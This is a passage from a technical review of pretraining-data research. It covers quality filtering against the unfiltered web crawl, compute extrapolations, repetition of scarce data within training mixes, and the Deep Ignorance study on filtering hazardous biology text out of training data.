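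Adding either kind of junk, in any amount, made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled documents gave a lower loss than the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens, for every amount except the largest. The largest amount was eight times the size of the pool, so only a ninth of the text was intact. With that mix, the loss was still falling when the runs ended at 100 billion tokens, and Mohri and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought it below the loss from the pool alone.

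Random strings did less harm than shuffled documents at first, but gave no consistent gain later, although adding 20% improved the loss slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings either limited memorisation or resembled real text, which also has words of similar length separated by spaces.

Some of the gain from shuffled documents could come from weaker memorisation, because any added text reduces repetition of the clean pages. After 11 billion tokens, a model trained on the pool alone has trained on each clean page about 16 times, compared with only five or six times if shuffled text makes up two thirds of the training set. But random strings also reduce repetition and did not help consistently, so the model probably learned something from the shuffled documents themselves.

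One lasting drawback was that the 330-million-parameter model lost its advantage in predicting the first token of a document when the shuffled text was twice the size of the pool. Even a larger model cannot tell whether a document is shuffled before seeing its first token. The loss has little effect on ordinary use because people rarely need only the first few tokens.

### How the crossing point moves

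A result from 670 million tokens can be extended to 240 trillion only if the pattern holds as the pool grows, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger samples. To save compute, they used RefinedWeb as the only filter. They defined the crossing point strictly, as the smallest number of training tokens at which a model trained on the unfiltered pool beats the lowest loss that a model of the same size reaches on RefinedWeb after any amount of training.

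For the 1-billion-parameter model, the crossing point moved from about one pass over the pool to about ten. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, give the number of passes over the RefinedWeb version of the sample that would use the same number of tokens, and the corresponding value of z = (R − 1)N/U, the ratio that determines the excess loss in Chai and Xiong's rule.

| Unfiltered pool | Passes at the crossing point | Training tokens | Equivalent passes over RefinedWeb | z for RefinedWeb |
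|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.67 billion | 8 | 77 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 23 | 85 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 77 | 58 |

When the pool grew 15-fold, the number of training tokens needed for the unfiltered pool to outperform the filtered corpus grew about 150-fold, because a larger filtered corpus can be used for longer before repetition makes it less effective. Chai and Xiong's rule predicts unrealistically high losses for values of z this large, but z still roughly indicates how heavily a run repeats its text for a model of that size. z stayed within a fairly narrow range while the number of training tokens changed greatly.

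Larger models needed far fewer passes to reach a crossing point, and smaller ones sometimes never reached one. The 80-million-parameter model did on the smallest pool but not on the 10-billion-token pool. After a hundred or more passes, the loss can start to rise even with tuned weight decay, so two curves that seem to converge may never meet. The latest crossing that Mohri and colleagues observed came after 121.6 passes, and they treat predictions beyond that as unreliable. Some of their other crossing points are forecasts, which they made by fitting a power law to the falling loss when a run ended too soon.

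### Extrapolating to the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute the full pool would need to beat RefinedWeb. They made one estimate with the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 600, about the ratio for DeepSeek-V4 counting only active parameters, and another with the number of passes over the pool fixed at four. For each model size, either condition determines one pool size at which the model just reaches the crossing point, and C = 6ND gives the compute. They then fitted a power law to compute and pool size and extended it to 240 trillion tokens.

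Both fits give about 10^30 operations, but for very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or some 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters on fewer than six tokens per parameter.

Current runs are far smaller. The largest known one, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) covers a December statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26. That total includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. In the same discussion,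 Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's next large pretraining run might take 1.5 × 10^27. Even that run would be more than 600 times too small.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase from Grok 4 in 2025 would take a little under five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030 and call 10^30 "far from an outlandish amount of near-future compute".

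Colin Raffel, whose group built C4, disagrees. In *Updates, April 2026*, Raffel (2026) accepts the experiments but says he "would have told the opposite story". He calculates that a run of 10^30 operations would take a few hundred years on 100,000 NVIDIA B200 processors, so filtering is clearly important at any realistic budget. Epoch AI's hardware data support his point. The largest data centre it knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100s. If each performs 10^15 operations per second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, the data centre would need about 110 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 400 data centres of that size.

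The growth trend may also slow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithms are improving so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. A run of 10^30 operations around 2030 therefore looks unlikely.

Raffel also thinks the estimate is probably orders of magnitude too low, because companies such as Google have larger crawls than Common Crawl and developers can add synthetic text. The values of z in the table allow a rough check. When R is large, z is close to ND/U², which equals C/(6U²). RefinedWeb keeps a fixed share of the pool, so if the crossing point stays near the same z, the compute needed to reach it grows with the square of the pool's size, and a pool ten times larger would need about a hundred times the compute. For the present pool, taking U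 as 13% of 240 trillion and z between 58 and 85 gives 3 to 5 × 10^29 operations, not far below the published estimate.

That agreement is mildly reassuring, but it depends on three rounded figures from one model size. The published fits rest on little more data. Each has at most one point per model size, and although the points lie almost exactly on a line (R² above 0.99), several come from interpolated or extended curves. The forecast also assumes a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiments. Finally, the 10^30 estimate is for beating RefinedWeb. A looser filter, such as the common-word rule, leaves almost four times as much text and could stay ahead of the unfiltered pool for much longer.

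### Why bad text might do no harm

Mohri and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for their result. The first is that a large enough model has spare capacity to handle bad text separately. They represent a model as a matrix of rank r, which can learn r independent directions. The training data come from k tasks, some useful and some junk, and each task needs one direction. The tasks have inputs that the model can tell apart perfectly. The lowest possible error is then

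noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the strengths of the directions in the data, from strongest to weakest. A direction is stronger if its task is more common or has a clearer signal. The model learns the r strongest directions and misses the rest.

Suppose there are three tasks with squared strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and the second is junk. A model of rank 2 learns the first useful task and the junk but not the other useful task, so filtering out the junk would help it. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the filter would not help. The same reasoning could explain why larger models did best with looser filters even when they never repeated any text. It also fits the one lasting harm from shuffled documents, because at the first token the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of text.

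The second argument concerns wrong answers. Mohri and colleagues assume that a large, fully trained model answers a question by weighing the training examples most similar to it. Let p be the weighted share of those examples that give the right answer. A filter passes right examples at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, so afterwards the share of right answers is pt/(pt + (1 − p)f). The model's loss on the question is the negative logarithm of that share, and the filter therefore reduces the loss by

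−log(p + (1 − p)·f/t)

This is positive only if f is smaller than t. A filter that selects for good style helps on such a question only if well-written pages are also more often correct.

How much it can help depends on p. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages matching the keywords of questions from four MMLU subjects, and asked the model GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The average number of pages per question was:

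| Subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Medical genetics has the highest share of refuting pages. If all pages there count equally, p is 0.92, and even a perfect filter would reduce the loss by only 0.08. A filter that kept 2% of the right pages and 4% of the wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.07. A very strict filter can do this by chance because it may discard nearly every page about an obscure question.

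Both arguments explain why bad text might not harm a large model, but not why unfiltered text did better than filtered text in the experiments. Repetition, which neither argument includes, is probably a large part of the reason. The extra pages could help because they contain useful information or because they keep the model from memorising the good ones. Mohri and colleagues don't settle which matters more, but they point out that the answer affects the case for synthetic data. If the rejected pages contain useful information, adding synthetic text to the filtered set may only postpone the crossing point, but if they mainly limit memorisation, synthetic text could do that better.

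### Objections to the experiment

DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage in the main comparison because it left only 14 million tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter model had about 70 parameters for each unique token. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still performed better once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. The filter keeps 2.1% of the text, so 100 million tokens correspond to a pool of nearly 5 billion, which gave DCLM-Baseline a sevenfold advantage in source text.

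The training recipe is a more serious concern. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the best value for models of similar size, trained on 200 million tokens, was between 1.6 and 3.2. These numbers are not directly comparable, because in the usual optimiser the shrinkage at each step also depends on the learning rate. Mohri and colleagues also used batches of 512 sequences, and Min found that 64 worked much better on repeated text. Better recipes help most where the model repeats its text most, so better tuning would probably move the crossing points later. The formula for L* minimises only over model size and training length, so "the best loss a dataset can give" means the best loss with this recipe.

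False statements remain a risk. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital of France if it trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen. Their search found few such errors, but it covered four academic subjects, chosen partly because the questions contain rare keywords. On topics where myths are common, such as diets or vaccines, refuting pages could make up a larger share, which would lower p. They acknowledge that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories and that a model may learn rare errors from it. A few wrong facts would barely change average loss.

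All the models were dense, meaning they used every parameter on every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, and Mohri and colleagues warn that these may be less stable and need more careful choices of data. The opposite might be true under the capacity argument, since separate experts could handle good and bad text, but nobody has tested this at the scale of these experiments or larger. Mohri and colleagues also used no curriculum (a planned order for the training text), gave no source extra weight and did no training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

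Unlike a modern crawl, the samples also contained few duplicates and, because the DCLM pool ends before 2023, little AI-generated text. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but they are unsure whether AI-generated text would.

### Why ten passes over strict data still won

Fang and colleagues found, in apparent conflict with these results, that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb. The two studies compared different filters, but they differ mainly in how much text each model had for its size. In the largest comparison by Fang and colleagues, the strict data had a z of only 4.5, while the filtered text has a z of 58 to 85 at the crossing points in the table above. The strict data therefore won in a run that repeated its text far less, relative to model size, than the runs in which filtered data lost.

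Fang and colleagues also stopped just before the loose data would have repeated. Mohri and colleagues kept training for several passes over the unfiltered text, except on the smallest pool, where one pass was enough for the 1-billion-parameter model. Their results bear out Fang and colleagues' expectation that loose data would do better when text is very scarce relative to compute, though for a looser dataset than Fang and colleagues had in mind.

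The trillion-parameter run with 20 trillion training tokens is much closer to the ten-epoch comparison. On DCLM-Baseline it would have a z of about 1.1. Hidden duplicates are a greater risk to this run than filtering itself. If DCLM-Baseline has only 0.65 trillion distinct tokens and near-duplicates count as full repeats, z rises to about 46, which is close to the range where filtered text did worse than unfiltered text. Removing the duplicates would not add new text, so the developer would then need a looser filter or another source.

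## Repeating a small part of a larger mix

A developer who wants a strict filter doesn't have to fill the whole run with strictly filtered text. Most training corpora combine a scarce, valued part (mathematics, a small language, the best web pages) with a much larger amount of ordinary web text, and the model rereads only the scarce part. If the scarce part has U unique tokens and makes up a share h of the D training tokens, the number of passes over it is

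R = hD/U

A 20-trillion-token run on FineWeb-Edu alone takes 15.4 passes, but at 30% of the mix the model would read it only 4.6 times.

### How often a model can reuse scarce text

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova and colleagues at Apple found that training on scarce text 15 to 20 times can be worthwhile if the rest of the mix is fresh. They did more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main set of runs, the scarce text was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German web pages, the plentiful text was English, and each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. They varied the German share and measured the loss on held-out German. The pattern was the same for French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

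When the German set was small and its share of the mix was high, the loss fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. If the share was too low, the model saw too little German. For the 50-million-token set, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model, which trained for over five times as long. At these shares, each model made about 20 passes over the German set.

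Repeating a whole corpus that heavily would greatly harm a model of this size. For the larger model, the ratio z = (R − 1)N/U is about 200, well above the 58 to 85 at which filtered text did worse than the raw crawl in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues.

Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the English text, which they say acts as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages memorisation. This is probably because an update that helps the model recite a German page but weakens its general grasp of language also raises its loss on new English pages, so later updates tend to undo it. They did not test this mechanism separately. When they trained models with 60 billion German tokens, enough to avoid any repetition, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss, so the English text helps only when German text is scarce.

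Repeating the German text 15 to 20 times gives the lowest German loss when the developer has no more German to add, but fresh German would still be much better. Models with unlimited German kept improving after those with small sets had levelled off. This is consistent with the finding that repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text only up to about four epochs.

The figure may also be too high for many training recipes. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found that a model tolerates the most repetition when its learning rate stays constant, and less the earlier the rate starts to fall. Sedova and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. The Tsinghua and ByteDance team did the same in its main runs but found lower best counts: five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four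 for Wikipedia and medical text. Its scarce sets made up a larger share of the training tokens, 2.5% to 10%, but within that range their size hardly affected the best count, so size alone may not explain the lower counts.

Most of these studies used dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, so their developers may have to repeat scarce text fewer times.

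More German data also lowers English scores. With 50 million German tokens, the smallest model averaged 43.7% on seven English tests at its best German checkpoint. With 1 billion, the best share of German was higher, and the English average fell to 39.7%, while the average on German versions of the tests rose only from 37.2% to 38.6%.

### A scaling law for mixes

To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues convert the mix into an equivalent amount of ordinary text. They apply the effective-data formula from Muennighoff and colleagues to the scarce part alone and call the result D_T. The whole mix counts as

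D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·D_T

where τ is the number of ordinary tokens that one scarce token is worth. The loss on the scarce kind of text is then

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Ordinary tokens never lose value here, so D_eff keeps growing after the scarce part has levelled off. Raising h reduces the supply of ordinary tokens and adds a direct penalty γh. A second version of the law covers several model sizes. It adds a term for model size N, as in the Chinchilla law, and lets A increase with N, so that a shortage of data hurts a larger model more.

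The researchers fitted the law to the first half of each run and tested it on the second. It explained 95% of the variation in German loss, with heavily repeated runs weighted more, compared with 78% for a version that counts repeats as fresh text. They also calculated the fraction of training tokens wasted by using the law to choose a share, meaning the tokens that a run with the best share would not have needed to reach the same loss. The median waste across their datasets was 26%, compared with 88% for the version that counts repeats as fresh text. For a model larger than any in the fit, the waste was 24% on mathematics and 58% on German. The law can narrow the range of shares worth testing, but a developer would still need to test them.

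Like the effective-data formula, the law cannot reproduce a loss that rises with heavy repetition, as the German loss did in the overfitted runs.

A developer with two scarce sources can apply the law to each one separately. Using constants from the German runs, Sedova and colleagues chose 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for a set of scientific papers. They also tried many combined shares for the two sources, dividing each share in proportion to the sources' sizes. The mix chosen with the law beat the best of these.

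### When repeating a tenth wastes a third of the compute

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reached a much less favourable result. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu. In the runs with repetition, 90% of the tokens were fresh, and the other 10% came from a small random sample of the same corpus, which the model read R times. Because the repeated share stayed at 10%, a higher R meant a smaller sample.

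The loss on held-out text was highest at intermediate values of R. The largest model, at 20 tokens per parameter, did worst with about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens, and the smallest did worst with about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens. Across the runs, the highest loss was only 1% to 4% above the loss without repetition. But loss falls so slowly with compute that, for the largest model, a run without repetition could have reached the same loss with 67% of the compute.

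If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, the waste would have been roughly a tenth. It was a third, so the repeated tokens made the model worse.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak in a linear regression where the model is given only some of the features that determine the answer. The missing features act as noise, which varies across fresh examples and tends to cancel out. But r copies of one example all carry the same noise, so their contribution to the error grows with r² instead of r. The model can fit a tiny sample exactly without changing its other predictions much, and a large sample repeated only a few times gets little extra weight. The damage peaks in between, when the sample is big enough to take up much of the model's capacity and is repeated often enough for the model to memorise it.

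These results are compatible with the benefit from 20 passes over German. In the FineWeb-Edu runs, the repeats displaced fresh text of the same kind as the test text, so repetition could not help. A developer with 50 million German tokens has no fresh German to use instead. Sedova and colleagues also chose the share that gave the lowest German loss, which doesn't measure harm to the model's other abilities. The number of passes also differed greatly, at 155 compared with 20 for German.

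The Tsinghua and ByteDance experiments suggest that repeating a domain's data a few times mostly hurts the model on that domain. When the researchers kept the share of mathematics constant but replaced fresh mathematics with two or four passes over a smaller set, loss on news and scientific papers barely changed.

Larger models may be harmed by fewer repeats. In the fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the most harmful number of passes falls almost in inverse proportion to model size, as N^−0.96. Extending the fit to 7 billion parameters gives about eight passes, which is within the range that developers might use. This is a long extrapolation from 344 million parameters, and the fit must break down at around 60 billion, where the most harmful number would drop below one pass. The models also trained with a weight decay of only 0.01, a tenth of the usual setting, so better training settings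 might reduce the harm.

### Trading quality against repetition

A developer can't increase the supply of text in a small language, but can get more text through a quality filter by lowering its threshold. Sedova and colleagues tested the filter case with 101-million-parameter models, mixing a scarce set of documents that the DCLM classifier ranked highest with ordinary DCLM text. They measured loss on the examples of good text used to train the classifier, and this choice probably favours strict filters.

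With every quality level cut to the same number of tokens, the strictest level always gave the lowest loss. When looser levels had more text, as they would in practice, the result depended on the length of the run. The top 5% was best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10% was best after that. Both excluded the top 1%, which was tested separately. After 30 billion tokens, the top 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. With five times as much starting text, the top 10% overtook the top 5% at about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, the top 5% stayed slightly ahead for all 30 billion.

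The crossing point still exists when the developer mixes in ordinary text, but the threshold is harder to calculate because they must also choose the share. The scaling law is least accurate here, with predicted shares typically off by a factor of three, compared with about 1.2 for German.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, put quality and repetition into one formula. They divided 3.7 trillion deduplicated tokens of English web text into six levels by classifier score, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. Level d, counting from 0 at the top, gives the model an amount of information

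I_d = f_d · U_d · log D · (1 − e^(−λR_d/log D))

Here f_d is the value of a token at that level, U_d is the number of unique tokens the mix takes from it, and R_d is the number of passes. The rate λ grows with the logarithm of model size, so a larger model gets most of a page's value in fewer passes. The predicted loss depends only on the total information I and equals 3.74·I^−0.044.

Fitting the formula gives f_d = e^(−0.92d), so a fresh token is worth about 40% as much as a fresh token from the level above. Repeating the best level is therefore better than using fresh tokens from the next level until the value of a repeated token falls to about 40% of the original, which happens after roughly 0.92·log D/λ passes. A larger model has a higher λ, so it reaches this point after fewer passes.

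Liu and colleagues searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters and a source of 500 billion tokens, with the number of passes calculated from the shares:

| Training tokens | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55% (6.6 passes) | 44% (1.8 passes) | under 1% |
| 500 billion | 50% (9.9 passes) | 49% (3.3 passes) | under 1% |
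| 800 billion | 44% (14.0 passes) | 43% (4.6 passes) | 13% (1.0 pass) |
| 1 trillion | 40% (15.8 passes) | 39% (5.2 passes) | 21% (2.1 passes) |

As the run gets longer, the best mix repeats the top level more and draws from further down the ranking. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion training tokens, the formula still takes 99% of the text from the top two levels and repeats the top one about 20 times. As in the experiments without repetition, the larger model does better with a looser filter.

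The formula was fitted to 27 runs with at most 1.2 billion parameters and predicted losses for models of up to 7 billion with a mean error of 0.15%. Doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%, so an error of 0.15% corresponds to about 3.5% of the information, and the largest error, 0.96%, to about a quarter. Across 25 new mixes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, enough to rule out poor mixes but not to rank close ones. Liu and colleagues trained a mix chosen by the search only at 2.5 billion parameters, where it beat the preset mixes, so the mixes in the table are forecasts. They also measured loss on five benchmarks, including MMLU, and such tests tend to favour strict filters.

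### Why small experiments pick the wrong mix

Developers usually choose the shares of a mix by testing several in short runs, which repeat the scarce part less than the full run will. Suppose a developer has 10 billion scarce tokens and gives them 10% of the mix. In a test run of 100 billion tokens, the model reads them once. In a run of 1 trillion tokens it reads them ten times, and in a run of 10 trillion, 100 times. The test measures the value of a 10% share when no scarce token is repeated, and an even higher share may well score better in it.

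In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this misleads developers. They mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. The full run had 3.74 billion training tokens.

Their remedy is to shrink the scarce set in proportion to the run. If a test uses 1/S of the training tokens and 1/S of the scarce documents, the number of passes is (hD/S)/(U/S) = hD/U, the same as in the full run. To imitate the 10-trillion-token run with 100 billion tokens, the developer would keep 100 million of the 10 billion scarce tokens. At a share of 10%, the model would then train on them 100 times. The table shows the best WikiText share for a 1.17-billion-parameter model with and without this step.

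| Training tokens | Best share, whole WikiText set | Passes at that share | Best share, shrunken set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

A developer relying on the shortest ordinary test would train on WikiText alone and go through it 32 times. That share of WikiText was off by 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the share from the shortest test with a shrunken set. With PubMed abstracts as the scarce text, the errors were 0.70 and 0.15.

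Shrinking has a smaller advantage in the fairest comparison, which is against extrapolating from ordinary tests at several lengths. Using two lengths gave an error of 0.09 on WikiText, about the same as one shrunken test, but took 19% of the full run's tokens for each mix instead of 6%. Using three or four lengths was more accurate than shrinking for this model, but took 44% or 94% of the tokens.

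An error of 0.10 can also be large in relative terms. The shortest shrunken test put the best share of WikiText at 5% when it was 15%, so the model would have read the set 1.6 times instead of 4.8. That test underestimated the best share for all five model sizes and both kinds of scarce text, probably because Zhou and colleagues shrank the data but not the model. With a sixteenth of the scarce text, the model has 16 times as many parameters per unique token, and the same number of passes does more harm. The smallest model, with 30 million parameters, had the worst result, an error of 0.55 compared with 0.25 for an ordinary test. It did best with about 24 passes in the full run, but the shrunken set was too small for it to learn much.

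Adding scarce sources to a mix also means running more tests. A single scaled-down test was not enough when the mix included both WikiText and PubMed. Extrapolating from tests at two lengths gave the best mix for a 757-million-parameter model, but a 124-million-parameter model needed four lengths to come close.

The method comes from model developers. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a large language model, describes removing duplicates from the whole corpus and then sampling documents so that small test runs repeat them as often as the final run will. The results of these tests were closer to those of much larger experiments than the results of tests without matched repetition. The tests also suggested that performance drops sharply when low-quality text is repeated for more than two epochs, while high-quality text remained useful for up to four. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found in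 their comparison that better datasets could not be repeated more times than worse ones. Reflection AI shrank its sources in the same way as MiniMax for Beam.

The best number of passes also depends on the size of the test model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, kept the scarce set at 100 million tokens and its share of the mix at 80%, and varied the model's size. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with eight. For a 520-million-parameter model, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, with half the training tokens.

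Wang and Kanamori used the loss curves of three small models to choose three candidate repetition counts for the large one. On both PubMed and a set of court decisions, the candidates included the best of the seven counts they tested at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from an 80-million-parameter model instead would have raised the loss by 0.85 on PubMed and 2.49 on the court decisions.

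The scarce set stayed the same size in those runs, and keeping it fixed lowers the best number of repetitions for larger models, as it does when the whole corpus is repeated. When the Tsinghua and ByteDance team increased the scarce text and the training tokens in proportion to model size, the best number rose slightly. A test that shrinks the model and the data together should therefore give a number that is about right or slightly low.

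## Removing dangerous biology from the training data

Developers have reason to filter for safety as well as quality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The best-documented safety filter comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study by the research lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so they removed text about dangerous biology before training. They reported "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities".

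### A keyword list, then a classifier

The filter targets the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover topics close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The test's creators also collected 24,453 scientific papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology.

In the first stage, the filter searches each document for keywords. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers. O'Brien and colleagues kept 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", that had at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. On a set of labelled documents, this stage flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

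In the second stage, a classifier scores each flagged document. The filter removes those that score above a threshold and returns the rest to the training set. The classifier is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much compute as training one of the models.

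The strong filter removes every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. This removes 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase of training. The weak filter treats the pretraining text the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removes 4.96% of documents. It replaces these with flagged documents that the classifier approved, which keeps the amount of science about the same.

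Most of what the keyword list flags is probably harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues used both stages throughout and removed only documents with a classifier score above 0.5, they lost 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as with the list alone. At the weak filter's lower threshold, even the classifier made obvious mistakes, rejecting an article about oil prices during the pandemic and another about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short.

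Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline. The other 50 billion were for the final phase, in which developers raise the learning rate again and use more specialised text. Half of this text was new web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, instructions with answers, and Wikipedia. Apart from the filtering, the training set-up was the same for every model.

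### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the choices alone. In the other, the model never sees the choices side by side, and its answer is the choice it rates most probable, adjusted for length.

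Four benchmarks measured general ability: MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). All scores are percentages.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Hazardous biology, choices not shown | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
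| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

With the strong filter, the model does no better than guessing on questions about hazardous knowledge when the answer choices are hidden, but it still scores about ten points above chance when they are shown. The alignment tax, measured by the average of the general tests, is 0.5 points for the strong filter and −1.8 for the weak one. Further training on hazardous text restores the missing knowledge only slowly, but a filtered model can still use such knowledge if it appears in the prompt.

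The more selective version, with the 0.5 threshold, lowered scores on both hazardous-biology tests by about three fifths as much as the strong filter did. A developer who is short of text might accept the smaller reduction to keep more data, or remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes.

Harmless biology is the subject most likely to suffer from the filter. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects they considered unrelated. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these overlap with WMDP-Bio. They show the two groups' scores in a bar chart and describe the effects as minor, but the scores in the table are for MMLU as a whole.

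Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are related to biology. If every subject counted equally, those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to lower the overall score by the 1.7 points seen with the strong filter. That is three times the fall on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, so if the overall drop is real, some of it probably comes from other subjects. Medicine is a likely source, because the 53 "unrelated" subjects include clinical knowledge and professional medicine, and the keyword list contains terms such as "immunosuppressive therapies".

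The text in the final phase may matter more for MMLU than the text in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered each phase with either a keyword list alone or a two-stage filter that adds a classifier, and trained a model for each combination. With the keyword list alone in the final phase, the model scored 43.2 whichever filter they had used in pretraining. With the two-stage filter in the final phase, the scores were 43.9 and 44.8. In its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI acknowledges "slight regressions in MMLU" from the strong filter.

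### How small a loss the benchmarks could detect

The weak filter's negative tax comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, the least stable of the four tests. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page published with the models, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.0 to 47.1 during the final phase, while its MMLU score rose. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues report a LAMBADA score of 51.9 for the unfiltered model at the same stage of training. Using that score would remove most of the weak filter's advantage. Extra training on multiple-choice questions then raised the score by almost ten points. Without LAMBADA, the average falls by 0.8 points with the strong filter and rises by 0.1 with the weak one.

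MMLU scores are steadier, but they can still vary by a point or two for no clear reason. The version of the filter that removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents lowered the final MMLU score by 0.8 points, which seems a lot for so little text. The scores from before the final phase are stranger. The unfiltered model scored 42.8 and the model trained with only the keyword list scored 43.5, but the model trained with the two-stage filter scored 41.0, although it had lost less text than the keyword-list model.

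The strong filter's drop of 1.7 points could be chance, and chance could hide a real loss of that size in another run. All five filtered models scored below the unfiltered one on MMLU, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Filtering may have caused a consistent loss, or the one unfiltered model used in all five comparisons may have scored a point too high by chance, which would make every filter appear harmful. A second unfiltered run would help distinguish these explanations.

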